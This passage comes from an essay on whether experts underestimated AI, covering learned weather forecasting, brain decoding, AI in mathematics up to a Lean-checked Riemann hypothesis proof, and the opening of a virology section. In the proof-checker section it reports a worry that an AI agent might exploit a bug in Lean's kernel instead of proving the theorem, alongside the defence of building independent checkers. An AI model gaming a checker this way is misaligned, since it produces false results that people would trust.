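and it is lowest when *a* equals the mean. If temperatures of 30°C and 40°C are equally likely, the best answer by this measure is 35°C, even though 35°C will not occur. The same averaging blurs storms and fronts, more so at longer range, as the uncertainty grows. A single run of a physical model, by contrast, produces one possible course of the weather, which may include the extreme.

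Checking forecasts only on days when a record was broken makes the problem worse. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would do extremely well on such a test, because it doesn't count false alarms. Schultz and colleagues described this flaw in 2021.

For a fairer comparison, Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles, Google's GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physical ensemble. They used temperatures over land throughout 2022 and counted false alarms as well as misses. They also included a version of the physical ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since most weather centres correct their forecasts before issuing them. For overall accuracy they used the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *x*, and *y*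 is the temperature that occurs, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*

where **1**[*y* ≤ *x*] is 1 if *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The first two rows of the table are for forecasts three days ahead and give the improvement over the uncorrected physical ensemble.

| | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | Physical, corrected | Physical, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
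| Better overall score | 25% | 17% | 14% | – |
| Better Brier score for record heat | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |
| Records observed for each one forecast | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |

The statistical correction accounts for much of the difference in overall accuracy between the physical ensemble and GenCast. It also seems to solve the problem of missed records, but with it the physical ensemble forecast about 39% more records than occurred (last row). The learned ensembles got the number nearly right.

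This is strong evidence against the general claim that learned models cannot forecast extremes. But it covers only heat in a single year, and a "record" means any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour, so unusually mild winter nights count too. Results for wind and rain may differ. A much warmer climate is a harder test. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* acknowledges that even its model, NeuralGCM, which combines a physical solver with learned components, does not extrapolate to substantially different climates.

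### Physical constraints and borrowed data

Schultz and colleagues' expectation about physical constraints, a version of the belief that a field's theory is indispensable, was wrong, at least for accuracy. WeatherNext 3 is trained to produce accurate probabilities, with no separate penalty for breaking the laws of physics. Physics can still help, since NeuralGCM matches the best learned or physical models on several tasks, but other models have done as well without it. Sceptics were right that the blurred output of the early models did not represent a physically possible state of the atmosphere. Learned ensembles largely avoid this by producing many separate forecasts, and in the 2022 comparison they also represented the pattern of temperatures across the map better than the physical ensemble did.

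Dueben and Bauer were right about the data. They recommended training on reanalysis first, because raw observations are noisy and full of gaps, and noted that the model would still need conventional data assimilation for its starting state. The leading models took this approach. They could outperform the physical model that helped produce their training data because observations had repeatedly corrected the reanalysis, bringing it closer to what the atmosphere did than the physical model's forecasts would have been.

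This dependence has practical drawbacks. Rasp and colleagues note that learned models inherit the errors of the analysis, and that the latest available analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old. WeatherNext 3 partly compensates for the delay by using hourly satellite images, but it still needs the analysis. When ECMWF upgraded its physical model in May 2026, Google added several months of experimental data from the new version to the training set so that WeatherNext 3 could adapt to it.

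ECMWF is now trying to do without the analysis. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that trains only on observations, without reanalysis, and needs no physical model to provide a starting state. Before each forecast, it processes the last 30 hours of measurements in six-hour windows. It has run in real time, where data can arrive late or not at all, but it uses only some of the available instruments. It comes close to the complete replacement that Schultz and colleagues asked about, though it was still a prototype nearly six years after their paper.

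## Brain decoding and neuroscience

Brain decoding means working out what a person sees, hears or types from a recording of their brain activity. Its main medical purpose is to help people who can no longer speak or move to communicate. Whether specialists underestimated AI is harder to judge here than in weather forecasting, partly because it is less clear how well the technology works. A decoder that contains a language model can produce a fluent sentence even if the brain recording contributed almost nothing to it.

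### Implants, scanners and sensors

Electrodes implanted on or in the brain give the clearest signals. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* describes a paralysed patient who imagined writing with a pen while a computer recognised the letters, at 90 characters a minute with 94% accuracy. But brain surgery is risky, so many researchers would rather record from outside the skull.

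Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows in fine detail where activity occurs, but it is slow. It measures changes in blood flow and oxygen, which the neuroscientist Alexander Huth called "a noisy, sluggish proxy for neural activity" in Physics World. The response to a single burst of activity takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. People speak 90 to 170 words a minute, so one image can mix the effects of 15 to 28 words.

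Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures its electrical voltages. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but the signals that reach the sensors are weak and blurred. Decoding continuous language seemed infeasible because fMRI was too slow to separate individual words, and MEG and EEG were too noisy to identify them.

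Early decoders mostly chose from short lists. Around 2020, decoders of imagined speech were still limited to fixed sets, such as two vowels or seven speech sounds, according to *Decoding Imagined and Spoken Phrases From Non-invasive Neural (MEG) Signals*. In *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings* (2022), Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues used three seconds of MEG to identify which of 1,594 candidate clips a person had heard. Their system chose correctly up to 44% of the time, but the correct clip had to be among the candidates.

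### Letting a language model guess

A pretrained language model makes the task easier because the decoder no longer has to read every word from the signal. It can compare likely sentences instead. By Bayes' rule,

P(text | signal) ∝ P(signal | text) × P(text)

The language model supplies P(text), the probability of a sentence without any brain data. A second model, trained on brain recordings, estimates how well the signal fits each candidate sentence. If the language model has narrowed the next word to "tea" or "coffee", even a poor signal may be enough to choose between them. Image decoders work similarly, with a pretrained image generator producing realistic pictures while the brain signal guides what it generates.

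In 2023, Tang, LeBel and colleagues used this approach with fMRI in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. Three participants each listened to 16 hours of stories. For a new story, a language model proposed continuations, a second model predicted the brain's response to each, and the decoder kept those whose predicted responses best matched the recording. It turned "I don't have my driver's license yet" into "she has not even started to learn to drive".

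Other passages were much further off. When the narrator described finding a single match to light a cigarette, one participant's decoder produced text about getting a car fixed and having a few beers. The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate,

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words, and *N* is the number of words in the true text. Tang's decoder scored 92–94%. Matuschak, in published reading notes, calls the figure misleading because the decoder aims for the gist. But judging a gist leaves more room for generosity than counting words. The decoder also needed a cooperative participant, and as Doctrow, in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, reports, people could defeat it by naming animals in their heads.

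### Brain2Qwerty

Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes typed sentences from brain recordings. For the first version, described in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), 35 healthy volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them while MEG or EEG recorded their brain activity. One network processed half-second windows of the signal, a second combined the windows across a sentence, and a pretrained language model corrected the result. The character error rate was 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. Levy, Zhang and colleagues reported rates of 29% and 65% in the journal version, *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (2026). With MEG, individual participants' rates ranged from 18% to 47%.

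The second version followed in June 2026. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The first version needed the exact time of every keystroke, but the second finds the characters in a continuous signal. Its average word error rate was 39%, and the best participant's was 22%. *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* (The Decoder) gives the results with and without a language model.

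| System | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brain signal only | 55% | 28% |
| With simple statistics of letter sequences | 43% | 26% |
| With a fine-tuned large language model | 39% | 31% |

The large language model improved word accuracy but reduced character accuracy, because it sometimes replaced a garbled sentence with a fluent but completely wrong one. For one participant, "cars are not allowed on this road" became "had she not fallen down the stairs".

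Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) contrasts Brain2Qwerty's 61% word accuracy with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The comparison overstates the advance. The 8% matches the score of Tang's decoder, which worked on stories people heard, while Brain2Qwerty relies mainly on signals from the part of the brain that moves the fingers. Paralysed patients cannot make those movements, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for them. Implants achieve word error rates below 2% for typing. Brain2Qwerty's accuracy improved steadily with more data, but only logarithmically, so each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of recording by the same factor.

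### Does the text come from the brain?

A decoder's output can come from language patterns the model has already learned, or from clues in how researchers prepared the data, rather than from the brain recording. Researchers can test for this by replacing the recording with noise and checking whether the score falls. Two groups did this for heard speech in 2026 and found that much of the apparent progress did not depend on the recordings.

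Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, mainly criticised a method from d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), who used recordings from 723 people in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*. For each word, the method cuts out three seconds of signal, starting when the word begins, and a network then decodes all the words of a sentence together. Jayalath and Parker Jones noticed that neighbouring windows overlap. By lining up the shared part, the network can work out how much time passed between two words, and so roughly how long each word lasted. Since "the" is much shorter than most words, its length helps the network guess it without using any brain activity. They tested the idea on the 50 most frequent words, where random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

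| Input to the decoder | Words correct |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| Synthetic signal, whole sentence together | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
| Synthetic signal without overlapping windows | 5.8% |
| Real MEG, each word separately | 9.5% |

D'Ascoli and colleagues had also shown that their model could decode words absent from its training data. This test guards well against memorisation, but it doesn't rule out the model's use of word length as a shortcut, because unfamiliar words also vary in length.

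Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, found the same problem in other systems. In one test, new participants heard sentences from the model's training data. The decoder got 36% of speech sounds wrong with real brain recordings but only 24% wrong with random noise, apparently because it had learned to recognise each sentence by its duration. When the researchers removed all the timing clues, the decoder identified words better from real recordings than from noise in only one of three datasets, and by a small margin. For whole sentences, real recordings had no consistent advantage.

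Some results hold up. Jayalath and Parker Jones found that timing explained little of the first Brain2Qwerty's performance, and the second version receives no keystroke times. Without a language model, that version has a character error rate of 28%, which is also hard to explain unless the brain signal carries information about typing.

Combining brain recordings with a language model to decode heard speech worked much better once Jayalath and Parker Jones decoded each word separately. They tested this on one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech, using 100 short sentences of the kind a patient might need and a vocabulary of 92 words. With five recordings of each word, the word error rate was 36.6%, compared with 73.8% for the language model alone. The error rate was 97.1% when they replaced the brain data with noise and 88.3% when they shuffled it between words, so the improvement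 depended heavily on the brain data. But the system was given the start time of each word and the number of words in each sentence, and its error rate rose to 55.2% when the language model's instructions did not describe the medical setting.

Image decoders raise the same doubt, because a pretrained generator will always produce a convincing picture of something. A demanding test would use kinds of pictures that were absent from training. *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reconstructions can be very accurate on particular sets of pictures, but that it is unclear whether the methods work under natural viewing conditions or on different scanners. It also warns that models might learn regularities in an experiment's timing instead of brain activity, which the 2026 controls later showed happening.

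### Pooling many brains

Researchers are building foundation models of brain activity using recordings from many people or animals. According to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, pooling these recordings helps because large groups of neurons produce similar collective patterns in different animals doing the same thing.

Pooling recordings also requires laboratories to publish them in forms that others can combine, so shared data and common standards matter as much here as the public archive of protein structures did for AlphaFold. D'Ascoli and colleagues used seven public datasets and two of their own, and Meta has set up a $5 million fund for open brain data.

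The benefits for decoding are less certain. *MEG-XL* presents a model trained on many people's recordings that matched earlier word decoders with about one hour of a new person's data instead of 50. But Zhang, Li and colleagues found that some models, including this one, scored about as well with noise as with brain recordings. A high score is therefore weak evidence without the right comparison, as it is for foundation models in other sciences that lose to simple baselines.

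### What neuroscientists expected

Neuroscientists recorded almost no forecasts of brain decoding that could be checked against later results. Most of the evidence that the results surprised them dates from afterward. Huth called the 2023 decoder "a real leap forward" in UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds*, and Meta's team described its own accuracy in 2026 as "previously thought exclusive to surgical implants". Neither remark shows what anyone had expected to happen, or by when.

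The available dated statements are mixed. In 2022 Jean-Rémi King, who leads Meta's research on the brain, said in Science News' *An AI can decode speech from brain activity with surprising accuracy* that the approach "could provide a viable path" for patients without surgery. In 2025, according to Gadget Review's *Meta's New AI System Translates Brain Activity to Text with 80% Accuracy*, he saw no path to products "because it's too difficult". King was hopeful in 2022 about what the technology might eventually do. His 2025 statement was a forecast of its impact, and no later result has contradicted it.

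Also in 2025, Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones wrote in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that non-invasive methods had "yet to surpass even chance on standard metrics", and presented what they described as the first result to do so. They built on the method of d'Ascoli and colleagues, in which two of the three later found the timing shortcut. In October 2026, the best word error rate that *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* cited for full sentences of heard speech was still 88%. A neuroscientist who doubted in 2022 that anyone would soon transcribe the ordinary speech a person hears from recordings made outside the skull would have been largely right, so this case is weak evidence for the thesis.

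### BrainBench

BrainBench tests whether neuroscientists or language models are better at predicting the results of neuroscience experiments. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Experts wrote a second version of each, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". The neuroscientists and the models then had to pick the real abstract from each pair.

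The 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The language models averaged 81.4%, and every one of them beat the human average. Counting only the answers from people in the top 20% for self-rated expertise on each item raised the human score to just 66.2%.

The models did not answer in words. The researchers measured each abstract's perplexity, which is low when a model finds the text easy to predict:

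PPL = exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

Here *t* is the number of word pieces in the abstract, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each piece given the ones before it. The model's choice was the abstract with the lower perplexity.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the real abstracts in training. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in draft. They did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the background and methods as well, not just judging which sentence sounded more natural.

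BrainBench is still easier than predicting an experiment before anyone runs it. Each question has only two possible answers, and scientists usually write the background of an abstract when they already know the result, so the background may contain hints. No one asked the neuroscientists how well they expected AI to do, so their low scores don't count as a failed forecast of AI. The scores do suggest that expertise helps less in predicting new findings than one might think.

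Much of the models' advantage may come from patterns in the literature. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a very small language model, with 124 million parameters, only on 20 years of neuroscience papers. It scored 63%, almost exactly the same as the human experts. A larger version, with 774 million parameters, scored higher than the experts.

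## Mathematics

Forecasts about AI in mathematics are easier to score than those about brain decoding, because many people wrote theirs down with a date, a few bet money on them, and a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI systems went from winning gold in a contest for school students to helping prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, which almost nobody had expected so soon.

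### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points in 2024, a silver-medal score, and 35 in July 2025, a gold-medal score. OpenAI also reached gold that month. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI used an experimental language model that it had not designed for the contest, and gave it the same time limits as the students, with no tools or internet access.

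Three years earlier, in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, domain experts had put the chance of this at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. Their Brier scores on this question were 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. This was not a failure by mathematicians, because the 169 participants were superforecasters and experts brought together to forecast risks to humanity, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

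Forecasts made closer to the event were much better. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 21 users answered *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024). Before the 2025 contest, their median forecast was December 2025, with a one-in-four chance of June 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's winning model was not public, so July's result did not settle the question, but the median was about right. By then the forecasters also knew about the silver medal, so gold required only a small further improvement. Epoch AI's preview of the contest, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, warned that the baseline was already high.

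### FrontierMath

Olympiad problems have known solutions and require techniques that a gifted student can learn. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a harder test made up of unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the hardest problems and expected them to remain beyond AI for at least several years.

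The expert panel that Murphy and colleagues surveyed in 2025 was also too cautious. Its median forecast was 75% for 2030 and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 55% for 2027. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), panel member Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and expected faster progress than most, recalls a forecast of 32% for the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%.

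AI therefore passed the panel's figure for 2030 more than three years early. Tao's comment was also wrong, because 22 months is too short to count as "several years", even though the phrase is inexact. His comment is better evidence about field specialists than the panel's forecast, because most of the panel were not mathematicians.

### The Millennium problems

Benchmark problems have known answers. Todd and many others had expected a wide gap between solving them and having a new idea. Sceptics on the expert panel pointed out that an Olympiad problem takes an afternoon, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium Prize Problem without solving it. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems.

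The table shows how far away a solution seemed to other forecasters. The AI researchers' medians come from VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* and from Todd. Murphy and colleagues surveyed the expert panel. The Metaculus dates come from Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI researchers | Even chance in 27 years, or about 2050 |
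| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | Even chance by about 2054 |
| 2025 | Expert panel (AI solves or substantially helps) | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 2025 | Todd | 7% by December 2027 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, Riemann hypothesis only | 2040s |
| November 2026 | Metaculus, Riemann hypothesis only | 2035 |

OpenAI announced a solution to the first of these problems on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow, and the problem asks whether an initially smooth three-dimensional flow can break down after a finite time. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute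 expert knowledge of the subject.

Specialists had come close using a different approach. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress he had made on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. As with AlphaFold, people in the field had done much of the preparatory work, and an argument about credit followed.

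The AI researchers' error is remarkable even for a long-range forecast. Suppose someone in December 2024 thought a solution was equally likely to arrive in any year if it had not come already, with an even chance by 2054. The probability of one by September 2026 would then have been

1 − 2^(−1.75/29) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. Their median had also moved about four years later since the 2023 survey, although Google's silver medal came between the two. Different respondents or wording could explain the change, but there is no sign that the medal made the researchers more optimistic.

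The panel's median forecast of 20% by 2030 was a much smaller mistake, and it is still formally unresolved because of the Clay institute's two-year waiting period. Panelists disagreed widely. For 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

A few people had expected much faster progress. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would do the same at proving theorems by 2030. The mathematicians who heard this took it as a joke, since it rested on two data points. *Calabi-Yau at 50* now calls the estimate conservative. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with a correct forecast in July 2025, which the AI critic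 Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy". We should not make too much of these successes, because with enough bold forecasts, some would have come true even if progress had been slower.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the Millennium problems concerns prime numbers, which become rarer among larger numbers in a way that is regular on average but irregular in detail. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and Li(*x*) is a standard smooth estimate of that number, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that for some constant *C* and all large *x*,

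|π(*x*) − Li(*x*)| ≤ *C* √*x* log *x*

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is off by at most roughly the square root of that number. For a trillion, that is an error of about a million in a count of about 37.6 billion primes. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems assuming the hypothesis was true.

Anthropic had given the problem to Claude, its language model, in the summer of 2026. The attempt failed but produced a smaller new result about the same mathematics, which Anthropic reported in August. In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that replaces the square root with *x* raised to some fixed power less than 1. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, worked out with Claude, of the full hypothesis and a generalisation of it.

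According to Alpöge, the proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated *m* times at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most *d*/*m* points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so Alpöge and Claude imitated its effect with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations from an advanced part of number theory. Alpöge chose the approach and a simpler setting in which to try it, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

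Forecasters were surprised even after the October result. The Metaculus date of 2035 somewhat overstates their error because, as Mowshowitz points out, users do not always update old forecasts. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window when someone asked.

The Riemann hypothesis is particularly good evidence because people had named it in advance, so its proof can't be explained as a lucky pick from a long list. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) observed in August that AI's greatest successes had come on questions posed by one mathematician, Paul Erdős, so it was reasonable to wonder whether his questions happened to suit AI. The results that OpenAI released in October raise the same doubt. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports 377 of them, most from a single prompt.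 But Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month, in *New Math from OpenAI*, that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. A mathematician who predicted that the AI would fail on a randomly chosen one would have been right about nine times in ten.

### Daniel Litt's bet

Daniel Litt, who works on number theory and algebraic geometry at the University of Toronto, recorded his views at nearly every stage. He had long been interested in using AI for mathematics. In March 2025 the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu bet him $250 that by 2030 AI would be able to write, without human help, number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Litt would judge their quality and pay $750 if he lost, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

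The odds reveal something about the probability he had in mind. If AI had a chance *p* of succeeding, his expected profit in dollars was

250(1 − *p*) − 750*p* = 250 − 1000*p*

which is positive only when *p* is below 25%. He was far more confident about joint work, and wrote in the same discussion that AI would quite likely be involved in a paper of this standard by then. He expected AI to do high-quality research of its own within a couple of decades.

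Litt (2025) explained his reasons more clearly in July 2025, after the Olympiad result. He noted that contestants spend an average of 90 minutes on a problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not "clearly on the horizon". The obstacles he listed were long context (keeping track of a large amount of material), long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but he wrote that some or all of these might soon be solved, or might have been already.

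By February 2026 Litt expected to lose the bet, and he conceded in early August, less than a year and a half after making it. OpenAI had just announced ten new results by its model Astra. Litt judged that no AI paper had yet met the bet's terms, but he conceded because he expected one to do so very soon.

There was good evidence for it. In May an AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. He conjectured that, among *n* points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for every positive δ. The disproof showed that this is false for some δ. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals* "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. However, this was a problem in geometry,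 and the bet required number theory, the field of the October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

The long timescale of research mattered less than Litt expected, because OpenAI could run thousands of agents at once. The Navier–Stokes result is also evidence against his worry about planning and consistency, since the coordinators supplied no expert knowledge. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence, because Alpöge spent months guiding the work. Unclear rewards, another obstacle Litt named, were not a serious problem for proving stated theorems, because a computer can check the proofs. They may still make it hard to decide which theorems are worth proving.

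Looking back in August, Litt said the models had acquired some of the missing skills more easily than he expected and did not need others. He thought they still lacked many of the skills human mathematicians use, but made up for them with superhuman abilities elsewhere, such as the breadth of their knowledge. He had also assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, AI did excellent work in what he called "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics. His description of what AI lacked may have been largely accurate, but he was wrong to think it needed those things to produce a top-level result, much as weather scientists were wrong to think an accurate learned model would need physical constraints.

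### Tao's co-author

Tao had made a better forecast in 2023. He wrote that he expected AI in 2026 to be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research if people used it properly and combined it with proof checkers, internet search and algebra software. The Riemann proof fits this description closely. A mathematician and a language model worked on it together, and a proof checker made the result trustworthy. If anything, Tao underestimated how much of the work the AI would do.

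Tao's forecast succeeded partly because it addressed an easier question than Besiroglu and Litt's bet. A co-author can rely on someone else to choose the approach and notice mistakes, whereas the bet was about AI working alone. Litt was also optimistic about joint work. Tao's forecast also had no rule for deciding whether it had come true, and people could disagree about what makes a co-author trustworthy.

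But Tao also considered the whole system that a mathematician would use in three years' time, including tools that make up for a language model's weaknesses, and other forecasters could do the same. In 2023 these models often made elementary mistakes in long arguments. Someone who considered only the model might have concluded that nobody could trust it with research, but a proof checker catches such mistakes however often the model makes them. Tao was still not a reliable judge of speed in general, as his comment on FrontierMath the following year shows.

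### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics has an advantage over most sciences because a computer can check its proofs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Proofs written for people usually skip steps that seem obvious, but the kernel rejects any proof with a gap.

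This makes it possible to train a model by trial and error. The model attempts many problems, the checker accepts or rejects each proof, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to accepted proofs more likely. Nobody has to mark the attempts by hand. It also makes large searches worthwhile. If every attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

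1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt produces a correct proof, is 0.1%, then 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one. A biologist might have to run 5,000 experiments to test 5,000 hypotheses.

Searching on this scale needs an extremely reliable checker. Suppose one proof in 1,000 is correct and a human referee catches 99% of the bad ones. The referee would accept about ten bad proofs for every good one. Such a referee is good enough for a few careful papers from colleagues, but not for thousands of attempts by a machine.

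Machine checking only partly explains the speed of progress. OpenAI's model won Olympiad gold without tools, writing its proofs in ordinary language. Developers can also train models on problems with known numerical answers, although a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. Some of the speed came from the models' breadth of knowledge, which in Litt's view made up for skills they still lacked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most of the evidence for training models to reason comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about whether the gains will spread to other subjects.

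Even a proof checker can contain errors. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. Lean's developers encouraged people to write independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner built one that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

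These precautions were soon useful. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two programs had confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis, not just a similar statement. Several checkers, including Breitner's, then accepted the proof. A human mathematician's 940-page draft of a different proof came out on the same day as Alpöge's, but according to Torres, readers using AI found problems in it within hours.

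### Understanding the proofs

Nobody can yet explain why Alpöge's proof works in terms other mathematicians could follow. His attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he described it as an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, perhaps very soon, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it will take years to extract the ideas.

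Some critics conclude that AI has not really done what mathematicians do. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. By this definition, a certificate in Lean is not a proof. They have a point about what mathematicians value, since most want to know why a theorem is true, and a good explanation often suggests new methods and questions.

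But "empty" is too strong. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the result confirms a large body of earlier work that had assumed the hypothesis, whether or not anyone understands the proof. Some AI proofs are also intelligible. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the October proof. The argument also does little to defend the forecasts, which were about whether AI would solve famous problems, and few of which required that people be able to understand the solution.

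The specialists' caution is better justified for the rest of a mathematician's work, such as building theories, choosing questions and passing on ideas. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics but the subject stalls anyway. He means this as a warning, not a prediction, and bases it on trends he already saw in August 2026. The number of papers was rising quickly, and he doubted that anyone was reading much of this work. Several groups were using AI to solve the same problems, and three had found very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously. Some of his colleagues had stopped discussing unfinished work because they feared that someone with an AI model would finish it first.

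Litt suggests that the profession is rewarding the wrong thing. Universities hire people who prove theorems because proving theorems used to require a deep understanding of the subject. If anyone can now ask a model to pick a conjecture and settle it, a list of theorems no longer shows that its author understands them. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) describes how the earlier disproof of the unit distance conjecture also strained the norms of checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone.

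Plenty of problems also remain. According to a Yam News report in November 2026, the Millennium problems still open included the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. After the Riemann proof, the price on a prediction market implied a better than even chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

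## Virology: test scores and laboratory results

Unlike a mathematician with a correct proof, a virologist with a correct plan still has to make the experiment work. This matters for public safety because AI that could guide untrained people through laboratory work might help some of them make dangerous viruses. Biologists and biosecurity specialists have forecast both how well AI would do on a written virology test and how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. AI matched leading virologists on the test years earlier than the forecasters expected, but it later helped beginners much less than forecast.

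### The Virology Capabilities Test

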